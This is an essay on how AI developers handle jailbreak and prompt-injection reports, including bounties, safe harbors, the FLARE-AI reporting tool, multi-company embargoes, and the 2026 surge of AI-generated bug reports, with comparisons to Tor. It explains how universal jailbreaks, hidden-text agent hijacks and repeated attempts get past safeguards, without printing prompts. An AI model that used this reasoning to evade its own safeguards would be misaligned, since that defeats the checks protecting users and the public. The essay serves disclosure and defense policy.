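Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already ran an invite-only bounty for safety faults in its released models. In the summer of 2024 it announced a second, for a safeguard it had not yet released. According to *Model safety bug bounty*, Anthropic would pay up to $15,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak in a high-risk area such as chemical or biological weapons. A universal jailbreak works on a range of forbidden questions, so it is far more useful to an attacker than a trick that gets one answer.

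The safeguard was a prototype of the company's constitutional classifiers, filters that follow a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the test, in which each participant received ten forbidden questions and could use any technique to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer them. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the test, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

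A public challenge in February 2025 had a different result. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes how outside researchers attacked a demonstration version of the model with the classifiers in place. Four entrants got through every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and together they won $55,000. The two tests used different versions of the classifiers and set different tasks, so their results don't establish that an open challenge finds more than a closed one. Still, the public test shows that the failure of 183 invited people was weak evidence that the approach would hold against everyone else.

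Later in 2025, Anthropic returned to testing classifiers before releasing them. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it again asked for universal jailbreaks, this time against an updated version that it was preparing in order to meet its own safety standard for more dangerous models.

These programs did count jailbreaks, and Anthropic deserves credit for paying people to attack the safeguard it most needed to work. But their scope was narrow. The classifier bounty did not cover harmful advice that Claude gave to teenagers, or a jailbreak that worked on only seven of the ten questions.

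The classifier tests also concerned safeguards that no customer was using yet, whereas the 2024 open letter had asked for protection to study models that millions of people were already using. Testing before release is a sensible place to start, since a fault found then harms nobody. The closest parallel in Tor is Shadow, the simulator in which researchers can try dangerous attacks without exposing anyone. But researchers can run Shadow whenever they like and publish what they find, while Anthropic decided how long its prototypes were available and, in the first test, who could try them.

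### OpenAI pays for faults it can fix

OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026, to run alongside its older bounty for security faults. Researchers apply to take part. OpenAI does not state in the announcement how much it pays or when participants may publish.

Much of the program concerns agents, AI systems that browse the web or use other software for a customer. OpenAI seeks reports of hidden text that can hijack a customer's agent and make it leak information or do something harmful. The program also covers agents taking forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways to evade its account bans.

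A hijack has to work at least half the time to qualify. The threshold saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes attacks that would be dangerous in practice. If hidden text on a web page hijacked one agent in five, it would not qualify, yet a page that 1,000 agents read would still hijack about 200 of them. If the attacker could try the same agent five times, and each attempt had an independent 20 percent chance, he would succeed at least once with probability

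1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67 percent.

Jailbreaks are outside the program's scope. OpenAI's example is a jailbreak that makes the model use rude language or repeat something easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

This is very close to Tor's distinction between ordinary faults and research problems such as website fingerprinting, which its 2017 bounty did not pay for. Both organizations are trying to avoid paying repeatedly for examples of a weakness they already know about. Tor's developers discuss research problems in public and ask for help, whereas OpenAI sends some kinds of jailbreak to private campaigns, such as those it has run on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Researchers have to apply for these campaigns when they come up. OpenAI's bounty gives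 someone with a different kind of jailbreak little reason to report it.

Private campaigns make sense for biology, because a successful jailbreak may produce instructions that should not circulate. But they do not meet the open letter's demand for independence, since OpenAI decides which harms to investigate, when, and with whom. OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers fails to meet it for the same reason. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects the members through an application process and commissions their work, and that some take part for as little as five to ten hours a year.

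Google had said by 2023 that it would expand its bounty program to reward research on AI safety as well as security. According to *FLARE-AI*, Google's vulnerability program accepts most prompt-based attacks but not reports of forbidden content, so its scope is roughly the same as OpenAI's. An outsider who makes an assistant leak a stranger's email can probably claim a bounty at either company, but one who makes it write something forbidden usually needs another channel.

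### HackerOne's template

A bounty pays testers for finding certain faults, but they also need to know whether the company will treat them as customers who broke its rules. On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research that any company using its platform could adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers sued by third parties. The safe harbor covers only AI systems the company owns or controls.

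The HackerOne guide for companies covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and other unexpected behavior, so a tester doesn't have to prove that she was looking for a security flaw. Under the guide, a company should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, and if they disagree, they should look to accepted practice. The company also cannot withdraw the protection after the work is done. These clauses answer the complaint about "final and sole discretion" almost exactly.

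| | Tor Project, 2021 | Longpre and colleagues' proposal, 2024 | HackerOne's AI safe harbor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over good-faith testing | None | None | None |
| If somebody else sues | Will make known that the research complied | Will make known that the research was in good faith | Will support the researcher |
| Bans | No accounts to close, but researchers can lose relays | Reasonable efforts to avoid them; appeals | No specific promise |
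| Who judges good faith | Rules do not say | Not the company alone | Not the company alone |

As written, HackerOne's text is clearer than Tor's, which doesn't specify which tests comply. But HackerOne's template doesn't promise that testers won't be banned, and this omission matters more for AI than it would for Tor. A company could adopt the template, keep every promise in it and still close the account of a tester whose behavior set off its monitoring, unless the exemption from its terms covered her case.

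Adoption is the other weakness. HackerOne's announcement named no company that had adopted the safe harbor. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to turn on the AI safe harbor separately. The older version for ordinary security research, introduced in 2022, is on by default for new programs. Even so, pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found it in only 171 of the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account in May 2026, or 29 percent. The audit's underlying data are private, so the figure is only a rough guide. But if it is roughly right, even fewer programs have probably adopted the AI version, since it is not on by default.

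Adopting the template also doesn't change which systems a developer's program covers. The developer could welcome AI research in general but exclude its most popular chatbot.

### The developers' own promises

The leading developers' policies are harder to compare because each company uses its own wording. OpenAI's promise came closest to covering people who study jailbreaks, among those Longpre and colleagues described, because it named research on model vulnerabilities and model safety. Their paper lists a safe harbor for Google in the text but not in the comparison table. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's brief, written by researchers who had also worked on the 2024 paper, found that none of the seven developers protected outside research comprehensively. For example, researchers could not jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to national security without breaking the companies'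 rules.

In early 2026, Anthropic's disclosure policy still defined good-faith research in computer security terms. According to CyberScoop, it covered testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and testers were to do no more than was needed to prove that the vulnerability existed. That limit works well for a hole in a login system, which a tester can prove by getting in once, but it is awkward for a jailbreak. A tester has to try a jailbreak on many forbidden questions to show that it is universal, and repeat it to show that it is reliable.

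In the policy, Anthropic also wrote that it supported researchers' right to disclose their findings and asked only to coordinate the timing, but testers were not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability without notice from the company. The terms CyberScoop quoted set no deadline, so a researcher whose report went unanswered would have to decide when she had waited long enough. A standard 90-day period would remove that uncertainty.

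Tor's promise not to sue also has gaps, though most people who study Tor hardly need it. But AI testers depend on the company's promise for everything they do on a closed model, and one that covers only login systems excludes most of the research people want to do.

### Should researchers be exempt from bans?

Developers write these terms to stop people who want the forbidden output. Their best argument against a research exception is that abusers could claim it too. Someone trying to get instructions for a weapon and someone testing whether the model will give them may type the same words, and the company's filters would treat both the same way.

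Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts in a month, and 50 of them belong to genuine researchers. If one in twenty of the others also claims to be doing research, the company receives about 500 false claims and 50 true ones. Staff have to investigate all of them, and they risk either letting abusers back in or rejecting so many claims that the exception is useless. The numbers are invented, but any company with millions of users and few researchers would face the same imbalance.

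A jailbreak can also have far worse consequences for a developer than it used to. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos model with added safeguards for public use. *License to Model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, recounts that the US Commerce Department intervened within days, citing reports that people could override the safeguards and use the model to create cybersecurity threats. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. A company in that position will want to control who tests its models and what they say in public. It also has a strong reason to make sure testers come to it first, and they are less likely to do so if they expect a ban.

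The researchers reply that the protection they propose depends on a person's conduct rather than on whether she calls herself a researcher. An abuser who never reports the jailbreak, or who uses the output to hurt someone, would not qualify when the case was examined. This seems right for lawsuits, because a court or company would examine the tester's conduct afterward, and a criminal would gain nothing from having claimed to be a researcher. A developer therefore gives up very little by promising not to sue, and it is hard to see a good reason to withhold that promise.

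The reply is weaker for bans, because they take effect immediately. If a company leaves a suspicious account open while it investigates, an abuser may get what he wants before the investigation ends. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest letting universities and nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. Under this system, the company in the example above could ignore the 500 late claims and check only the accounts that had registered before it flagged them.

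Anthropic already does something like this on a small scale. It says in a description of its safeguards that it gives some users access without the classifiers after manually checking whether their organization is legitimate, whether they follow its policies and how well they protect information. The last check is important for research on weapons, because dangerous answers could leak even if the researcher is honest. The same scrutiny is much harder to justify for someone testing a chatbot for racial bias, whose results would harm hardly anyone if they leaked.

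Researchers also argue that bans fall mainly on the wrong people. An academic who depends on her account and publishes under her own name has much more to lose than an abuser, who can open another account and has no reputation to protect. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, told US policymakers that without independent research nobody can know whether the AI systems already in use are safe. Bans slow abusers down, and companies may catch many of them before they do harm, but bans also keep honest testers away from the faults that abusers are already exploiting. Longpre and colleagues accept that nobody has measured which effect is larger.

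Registration through institutions also favours people who already belong to one. Southen, the artist whose Midjourney account kept disappearing, might have had nobody to vouch for him. The people who showed in 2012 that tagging gave attackers an advantage on Tor used pseudonyms, and in 2026 Tor was still crediting reporters known only by pseudonyms. An AI developer that required a university email address would protect many academics but miss people like these. The appeals process would matter most to them, because a tester could use it to show what she had tried, when she had reported it and what she had done with the output, and ask for her account back.

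## 2024 to 2026: who is told about a jailbreak, and whether it can be fixed

A tester who keeps her account still has to get her finding to someone who can act on it. Someone who finds a serious fault in Tor's software writes to one email list. Longpre and colleagues studied how people report flaws in AI systems and found that many AI researchers did not know which reporting channels existed or which ones covered their finding. People post many jailbreaks on social media instead.

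### Twelve ways to report a flaw

The study compared 12 reporting systems. Anthropic and Google run one each, and OpenAI runs two. The others belong to organizations that coordinate repairs across the software industry, such as CERT at Carnegie Mellon, and to public databases of AI incidents. Between June and August 2025 the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including AI developers, universities and bug bounty companies.

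Only three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organizations after receiving a report. OpenAI's vulnerability form has 7 fields, while the one from MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, has 53.

These counts come from forms and written policies, so they don't show what recipients do with a report. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same flaw.

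The forms also leave out information that recipients need. Developers told the researchers that they want to know the model, its version, and how the tester reached it, since customers can use Claude through Anthropic's website, through a programming interface, or inside another company's product. Of these details, most forms include only the model's name. Only CERT's and Google's forms include a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, which is the first thing Tor's developers check.

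### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built a system, FLARE-AI, to replace this repeated form-filling. Reporters first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow. Reporters have to fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

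If the third answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Of the 12 older systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

FLARE-AI produces a report in a standard format that other organizations' software can read. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the models the reporter named, and she chooses which of them receive the report. She can also download it and send it herself. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so it doesn't create a collection of unrepaired flaws that someone could steal.

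CERT is one of the recipients. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT staff will review incoming reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with other affected companies, and they can issue CVE numbers. In 2014, researchers at the same center declined to give Tor the details of their attack. A reporter who is concerned by that history can leave CERT off the list of recipients.

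Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, announced the release of FLARE-AI on July 1, 2026. It was then a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. They estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organizations could otherwise take a day or more.

Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints about confusing terms and missing "unknown" options led to changes. These trials provide good evidence about the form but little about how companies respond to the reports. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. A useful test would measure how long each affected developer takes to respond to a flaw with and without FLARE-AI.

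### Why one jailbreak can affect many companies

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) points out that some weaknesses are common to all models of a similar type and that a better training dataset does not remove them. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a prompt that defeats one model's refusals has a fair chance of defeating another's. Many products also run on another company's model and inherit its flaws.

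In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center published a notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. According to Cybersecurity News' *New Inception Jailbreak Attack Bypasses ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, & Copilot*, the jailbreaks affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Nearly identical prompts worked on all of them.

Another case comes from 0DIN, a program run by Mozilla that pays for reports of flaws in AI models. 0DIN (2026) lists one jailbreak that worked on 13 models from seven developers. It dates the disclosure to July 14, 2025 and the publication to February 12, 2026, almost seven months later, and credits the researcher by name. The affected models include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so the method worked on a model that came out after the report. (0DIN rated the jailbreak's severity as low.)

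Tor rarely has this problem. Every relay runs the same program, C Tor. The Tor Project maintains both C Tor and Arti, a second version written in another programming language, so one email reaches the people who can repair either. The main exception is a fault in outside software such as Firefox, which the Tor Project reports to that software's developers, who can repair it for everyone. When a jailbreak works on seven companies' models, no single developer can repair it for everyone, so somebody has to tell each company, and each has to deal with it separately.

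### Who may pass a report on

A tester's contract may prevent her from disclosing a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, examined the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic offer for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers before release. Participants in both bounties must sign nondisclosure agreements with no end date. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same flaw.

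Anthropic has been more open elsewhere. Its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that developers need a way to tell each other about serious risks and their remedies. The company's general disclosure policy, which it closed in May (Anthropic, 2026), asked researchers to report shared vulnerabilities to every affected organization and promised never to restrict such reports. Anthropic later opened a program for jailbreaks that make its Fable 5 model help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a nondisclosure agreement and can also report it to other companies.

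Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, because Anthropic opened the cyber program after the US government had forced Fable 5 off the market. That is plausible, but the two dangers also differ. If a model reveals a flaw in a piece of software, the owner can fix it. Nobody can protect people against a new pathogen nearly as quickly, so a company has better reasons to keep a biological jailbreak secret for a long time. Those reasons don't justify withholding it from another developer whose model gives the same answers.

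A researcher without a bounty contract may get no response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that developers may avoid acknowledging such reports because a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues them. They cite legal scholars who warned of this incentive, but no evidence that it caused the silence in this case, which understaffing could also explain.

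Some people pay to learn of jailbreaks early. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists 61 public reports and 601 hidden ones, and advertises that customers can see reports hundreds of days before the public. Customers may use the reports to protect their own products. But selling early access gives 0DIN a commercial reason to keep reports hidden that Tor's developers do not have.

Several proposals would have a neutral body pass reports on. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from CRFM, Stanford's research center on large AI models, called for a Disclosure Coordination Center to send standardized reports to everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would also grade each jailbreak, notify all affected developers at the same time, set an embargo, and pay and credit the finder. It would publish how long each company took to fix its models. The Frontier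 Model Forum, an industry group, already has an agreement that lets members such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about jailbreaks. Outsiders can't tell how much members use the agreement, and it does not help non-members.

### A patch and a lower success rate

When Tor's developers repair a fault, their public registry records the version in which it appeared and the version that fixed it, so anyone can install both and check. Cattell and Ghosh explain that AI models are harder to check because a developer may have to retrain a model, change its design or narrow its purpose, and the flaw may appear only some of the time. Customers also often can't see which version they are using. When a jailbreak stops working, the tester may not know whether the company fixed it or the attempt failed by chance.

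Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of a repair. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. The export controls followed on June 12, and by June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work.

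A block rate of 99 percent is impressive, but it differs from a patch. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds once in 100 attempts and each attempt is independent. Somebody who tries it 200 times will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 percent.

If a software patch has closed a hole completely, an attacker gains nothing by trying 200 times instead of once. Anthropic reports that the rare answers that got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker, so the remaining risk in this case was small. A developer can also notice 199 blocked requests from one account and close the account. A low success rate is therefore much more useful to a company that monitors its users.

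The 99 percent figure also covers just one technique. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN tried its stock of known jailbreaks on three of Anthropic's models. 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5 on the day of its release. The withdrawal cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum, and 0DIN sells this kind of data. Even so, the fall from 130 to 11 suggests that developers can make old methods much less useful without a complete fix.

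*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how quickly the balance shifted toward attackers in early 2026. In January, Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of attacks on its newest defenses had produced no universal jailbreak. In February, the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated method for attacking closed models. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

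CNAS considers all models vulnerable to jailbreaks in principle, because a model learns the line between allowed and forbidden requests from examples and can only approximate it. Anthropic agrees that making any model immune to them is "probably impossible".

Google gives a similar reason for not running a disclosure program for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. These positions are compatible. Anthropic dealt with one technique in less than three weeks, but its model will remain vulnerable to others for the foreseeable future. Reports can still help, because a company can't block a technique it has never heard of.

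A more useful question is how much an attack costs after a repair. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models. Similarly, under the Tor Project's proposed threat model, a defense against traffic confirmation is worth building if it makes the attack less accurate, even if it can't stop it.

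### Models that nobody can recall

These repairs depend on the model running on its developer's machines. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer can release a safer version later, but the old copies will still work.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight models of this kind for MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They gave the models 264 harmful requests, then the same requests disguised with known jailbreaks. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 percent to 18.65 percent.

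The three smaller models got worse by about 21 percentage points. Given the average for all eight models, this implies that the five larger ones barely changed on average, and three of those gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. A model that relies on this could fail against a jailbreak that looks unfamiliar. The sample is small, though, and the software that graded the answers made more errors than its designers wanted.

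Tor's directory authorities can drop a dangerous relay from their list, but no such list exists for downloaded models. The only ones left to warn are the companies that run open models for customers, which can add their own filters. These companies should be among the first to hear of a jailbreak, but a reporter who writes only to the model's developer may not reach them.

### Tor's research class, tried on jailbreaks

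If nobody knows a workable fix for a weakness, Tor classes it as research and discusses it in public. For other weaknesses, a researcher can ask for up to 60 days of secrecy. To apply this rule to jailbreaks, a developer would have to separate those it can fix from those it can't.

| Finding | Closest case in Tor | What 60 days of secrecy could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A coding mistake leaves a filter switched off in one product | Ordinary software fault | A complete repair |
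| A jailbreak that a new classifier can recognize | Fault with a partial repair | A much lower success rate |
| A jailbreak that works on many companies' models | Fault in outside software | Repairs at the companies that act in time |
| An automated method of finding new jailbreaks | Traffic confirmation | Better monitoring, but no cure |
| A jailbreak of a model that people have downloaded | None | Filters at hosting companies, and nothing for private copies |

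The first kind is simple, since the code did not do what its developers intended. The second is probably the most common kind that a company would want to hear about. In January 2025 the CERT Coordination Center gave one such jailbreak, of a single OpenAI model, its own numbered notice, as it would for a vulnerability in a web browser. The Fable 5 repair suggests that 60 days can be long enough to fix this kind, although Anthropic was working under unusual pressure.

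An embargo is harder to manage with many companies. Suppose eight developers receive a report and each has an 80 percent chance of lowering the jailbreak's success rate adequately within 60 days. If they work independently, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.8^8, or about 17 percent. The coordinator will usually have to choose between extending the embargo for the slowest company and publishing while some models are still exposed. Somebody else may also find the jailbreak during the embargo, since thousands of people try to jailbreak popular chatbots. Tor ends an embargo if somebody else finds the fault.

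Automated attack methods most resemble traffic confirmation. They exploit the way models learn, and a developer who blocks the jailbreaks produced so far can expect the methods to produce more. Under Tor's rule, researchers would discuss such methods openly from the start.

Tor's developers treat the lack of a fix as a reason for openness. Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view in a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, where it may raise a jailbreak's rating if no fix is likely soon. Publication also makes a jailbreak more severe on this scale, because a jailbreak gets the highest score for "discoverability" if it is already public and a score of zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

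Each approach makes sense for its system. An attacker who has read a paper on traffic confirmation still has to run relays or watch internet links at both ends of a Tor connection, which takes money or legal power. A working jailbreak, by contrast, can be text that anyone can paste into a chatbot.

The people at risk also differ. Tor's users can act on a warning, as in 2014, when Dingledine suggested that operators of onion services consider moving their servers. Knowing which prompt helped someone build a chemical weapon wouldn't help its possible victims protect themselves.

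This argument for secrecy depends on what the jailbreak makes available. The first criterion in Anthropic's scale is how much a jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has. If it adds nothing, the rating is zero, however well the jailbreak works. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else did would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner detects the vulnerability.

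By that standard, the Amazon finding was minor. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, found that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code. Publishing the technique would have given attackers little they could not already get. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear is even less dangerous, and Tor's practice of open discussion suits it well.

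### How much to publish

The disagreement is therefore mostly about dangerous jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should not publish a working method until the developer has had time to respond. They object to permanent secrecy, which they think protects companies' reputations more than the public. Policymakers can't judge how dangerous a model is if everyone who has broken its safeguards has signed an agreement to keep quiet. Some researchers refuse to sign and publish on social media instead, so the developer gets no warning.

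Anthropic's policy sets deadlines for disclosing vulnerabilities that it finds in other people's software. It normally aims to share details with defenders after 30 days for the most serious faults and 45 days for others, though a patch can change the timing. These faults can usually be fixed completely, which justifies treating jailbreaks somewhat differently, but not keeping a resolved jailbreak secret forever.

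The best argument for caution is that publication is irreversible. Maple and colleagues treated every release of results as irreversible and judged each by the worst harm that could realistically follow. They published the models' overall grades and, averaged across all eight models, the results for each type of harm and each broad category of attack. They withheld the prompts, the code and the identity of the specific attacks, and kept the full records for authorized reviewers. A second reason for withholding this material was that developers could train their models to pass a published test without making them any safer.

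For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across models. For child sexual exploitation, they plan to publish each model's results in later versions, once they can report margins of error, because child-safety experts advised that organizations responding to such abuse would find these results valuable.

This approach means that everyone else has to trust results they can't reproduce. So far, one of MLCommons' member organizations has reviewed the attack code. Tor's research, by contrast, depends on other groups rerunning attacks and sometimes finding that they work less well than their authors thought. Dingledine couldn't have criticized the 2013 guard studies if their methods had been secret.

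Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise that keeps more of this openness. A nondisclosure agreement would cover the full prompts and the harmful answers. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner. A general description can still help a skilled attacker by showing which kinds of attack are worth trying. But customers and governments also learn from it that a safeguard failed, and they need to know that most when no fix exists.

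For jailbreaks without a fix, a 60-day limit on secrecy could reasonably apply to the existence of the flaw, the models affected and the measured success rate. The working prompts could stay secret for longer if they expose a serious danger. The developer should not decide alone how long, since it benefits from the secrecy.

CNAS would give that decision to the government. It proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA) receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and authorize public disclosure. The two agencies have access to classified expertise on weapons that no private clearinghouse could match. But the NSA also spies on foreign computer systems, so it might prefer that a flaw in a Chinese model stay unfixed.

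The Fable 5 case also gives developers a reason to fear such a process. The government acted while people still disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking it to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organized the letter, said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". If one report can get a company's best model taken off the market, the company may prefer not to receive reports.

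CNAS proposes agreeing in advance on how to measure severity, using criteria close to Anthropic's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would add an appeal to an independent expert, because developers now grade reports by rules that outsiders often can't see. A private clearinghouse could grade reports without the NSA's conflict of interest, but it would have a different one, because under their plan the developers whose models it graded would pay for its bounties.

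## 2026: more attack reports than the defenders can check

Someone has to read each report before a project can apply its rules on secrecy, payment or credit. Projects could keep up when finding a fault, or writing a convincing account of one, took a skilled person days. By 2026 AI models could do either in minutes, and several projects that had invited reports for years withdrew part of the invitation.

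### Bounties that closed

curl, a free program for transferring data that many other products rely on, had run a bug bounty since April 2019. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that payments would stop on January 31, in an attempt to reduce what he called "terror reporting". TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". curl also stopped helping researchers to collect rewards from anyone else.

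Stenberg objected to how long bad reports took to disprove, not to AI itself. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. When curl ended its bounties, it also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub. It decided within weeks that the move was a mistake and returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying for reports, as *curl security moves again* (2026) explains.

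In March, submissions to Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled within three weeks. Most were false alarms or poor AI-written findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Some senders were beginners, some were experienced researchers misled by their AI tools, and others had built systems that scan software and submit reports with no human involved. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April.

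On October 1 Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027. The company explained that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google kept its other bounties open, including the one for its AI products.

An increase in reports can overwhelm a small team even when it uncovers more real faults. Suppose the team receives 20 reports a month, five of them genuine, and needs four hours to check each one. Checking takes 80 hours, or 16 for each real fault. If submissions quadruple while the genuine ones only double, checking alone takes 320 hours a month, about two people's full-time work, or 32 hours for each real fault.

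Large companies seem to be coping better. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), chief executive Kara Sprague says payments to researchers rose 26 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Her company sells bounty programs, so she has an interest in reporting good news. But its customers pay for valid findings, which suggests that the number or value of valid reports grew. She expects routine findings to earn less because automated tools now find them easily.

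### Whether Tor still pays

The Internet Bug Bounty, the shared fund behind Tor's rewards, stopped taking new claims on March 27. It had operated since 2013 and gave 80 percent of each reward to the finder and 20 percent to the project that fixed the fault. In its notice, the fund gave a different reason from curl's, saying that AI-assisted research was finding faults faster than open-source projects could fix them and that paying for more findings therefore no longer served its purpose.

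The pause seems to be continuing. A HackerOne spokesperson confirmed the pause in late May, in a news story carried by Blizine, but did not say directly whether AI-written reports had caused it. The notice was still up in June, and there has been no sign of a restart since.

After the pause, the Tor Project still listed no source for its rewards other than the fund, so anyone who reports a new fault in Tor can expect to be thanked but probably not paid. The fund promised to honor claims it had already received, but its rules let a finder claim only after the project has published a repair. Tor released repairs for two remote crashes on March 25, which would have left an outside finder two days to claim before the pause. Someone who reported another fault just as early would have been too late if its repair came out in May.

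Node.js, a widely used system for running programs on servers, lost its bug bounties in the same way. *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project depends on volunteers and has no budget of its own for bounties. The project still accepts reports.

Tor continued to allow AI in its bounty program, but on April 22 it added a rule that it would close AI-generated findings as merely "informational" unless somebody had checked them thoroughly by hand and supplied a working demonstration. On May 2 it also asked researchers to name the tools they had used, including any language model.

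The rule sensibly moves the work of checking from the developers to the sender, who chose to create it. But it depends on labeling reports by whether AI was used, which a sender can conceal, and people can also write baseless reports without AI. Asking every sender for a demonstration would avoid arguments over who wrote the text, though some real weaknesses are hard to demonstrate safely on a network that other people are using.

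### Tor's advisories in 2026

The Tor Project's *Security Release 0.4.9.11*, from June, described the reports it was receiving as "some very good and some very sloppy". The good ones led to repairs. The *tor daemon Changelog*, a guide for people who run relays, lists 32 registry numbers for security faults fixed between March 25 and November 13 in C Tor, the main version of the software. The Tor Project's own registry has the figures for earlier years.

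| Year | Registry entries for all Tor software | Entries for C Tor |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 13 | 13 |
| 2018 | 6, including a false alarm | 6 |
| 2019 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 5 | 5 |
| 2021 | 9 | 9 |
| 2022 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023 | 7, including a blank entry | 4 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 |
| 2025, to November | 1 | 0 |
| 2026, to November 13 | at least 32 | at least 32 |

The numbers assigned in 2026 run up to 75. The other 43 may belong to Arti, Tor's newer version, to faults not yet fixed, or to false alarms. CVE numbers jumped similarly. stack.watch's *Torproject Torproject* counts 14 for Tor's software in 2026, compared with one in 2025 and no more than six in any earlier year since 2018.

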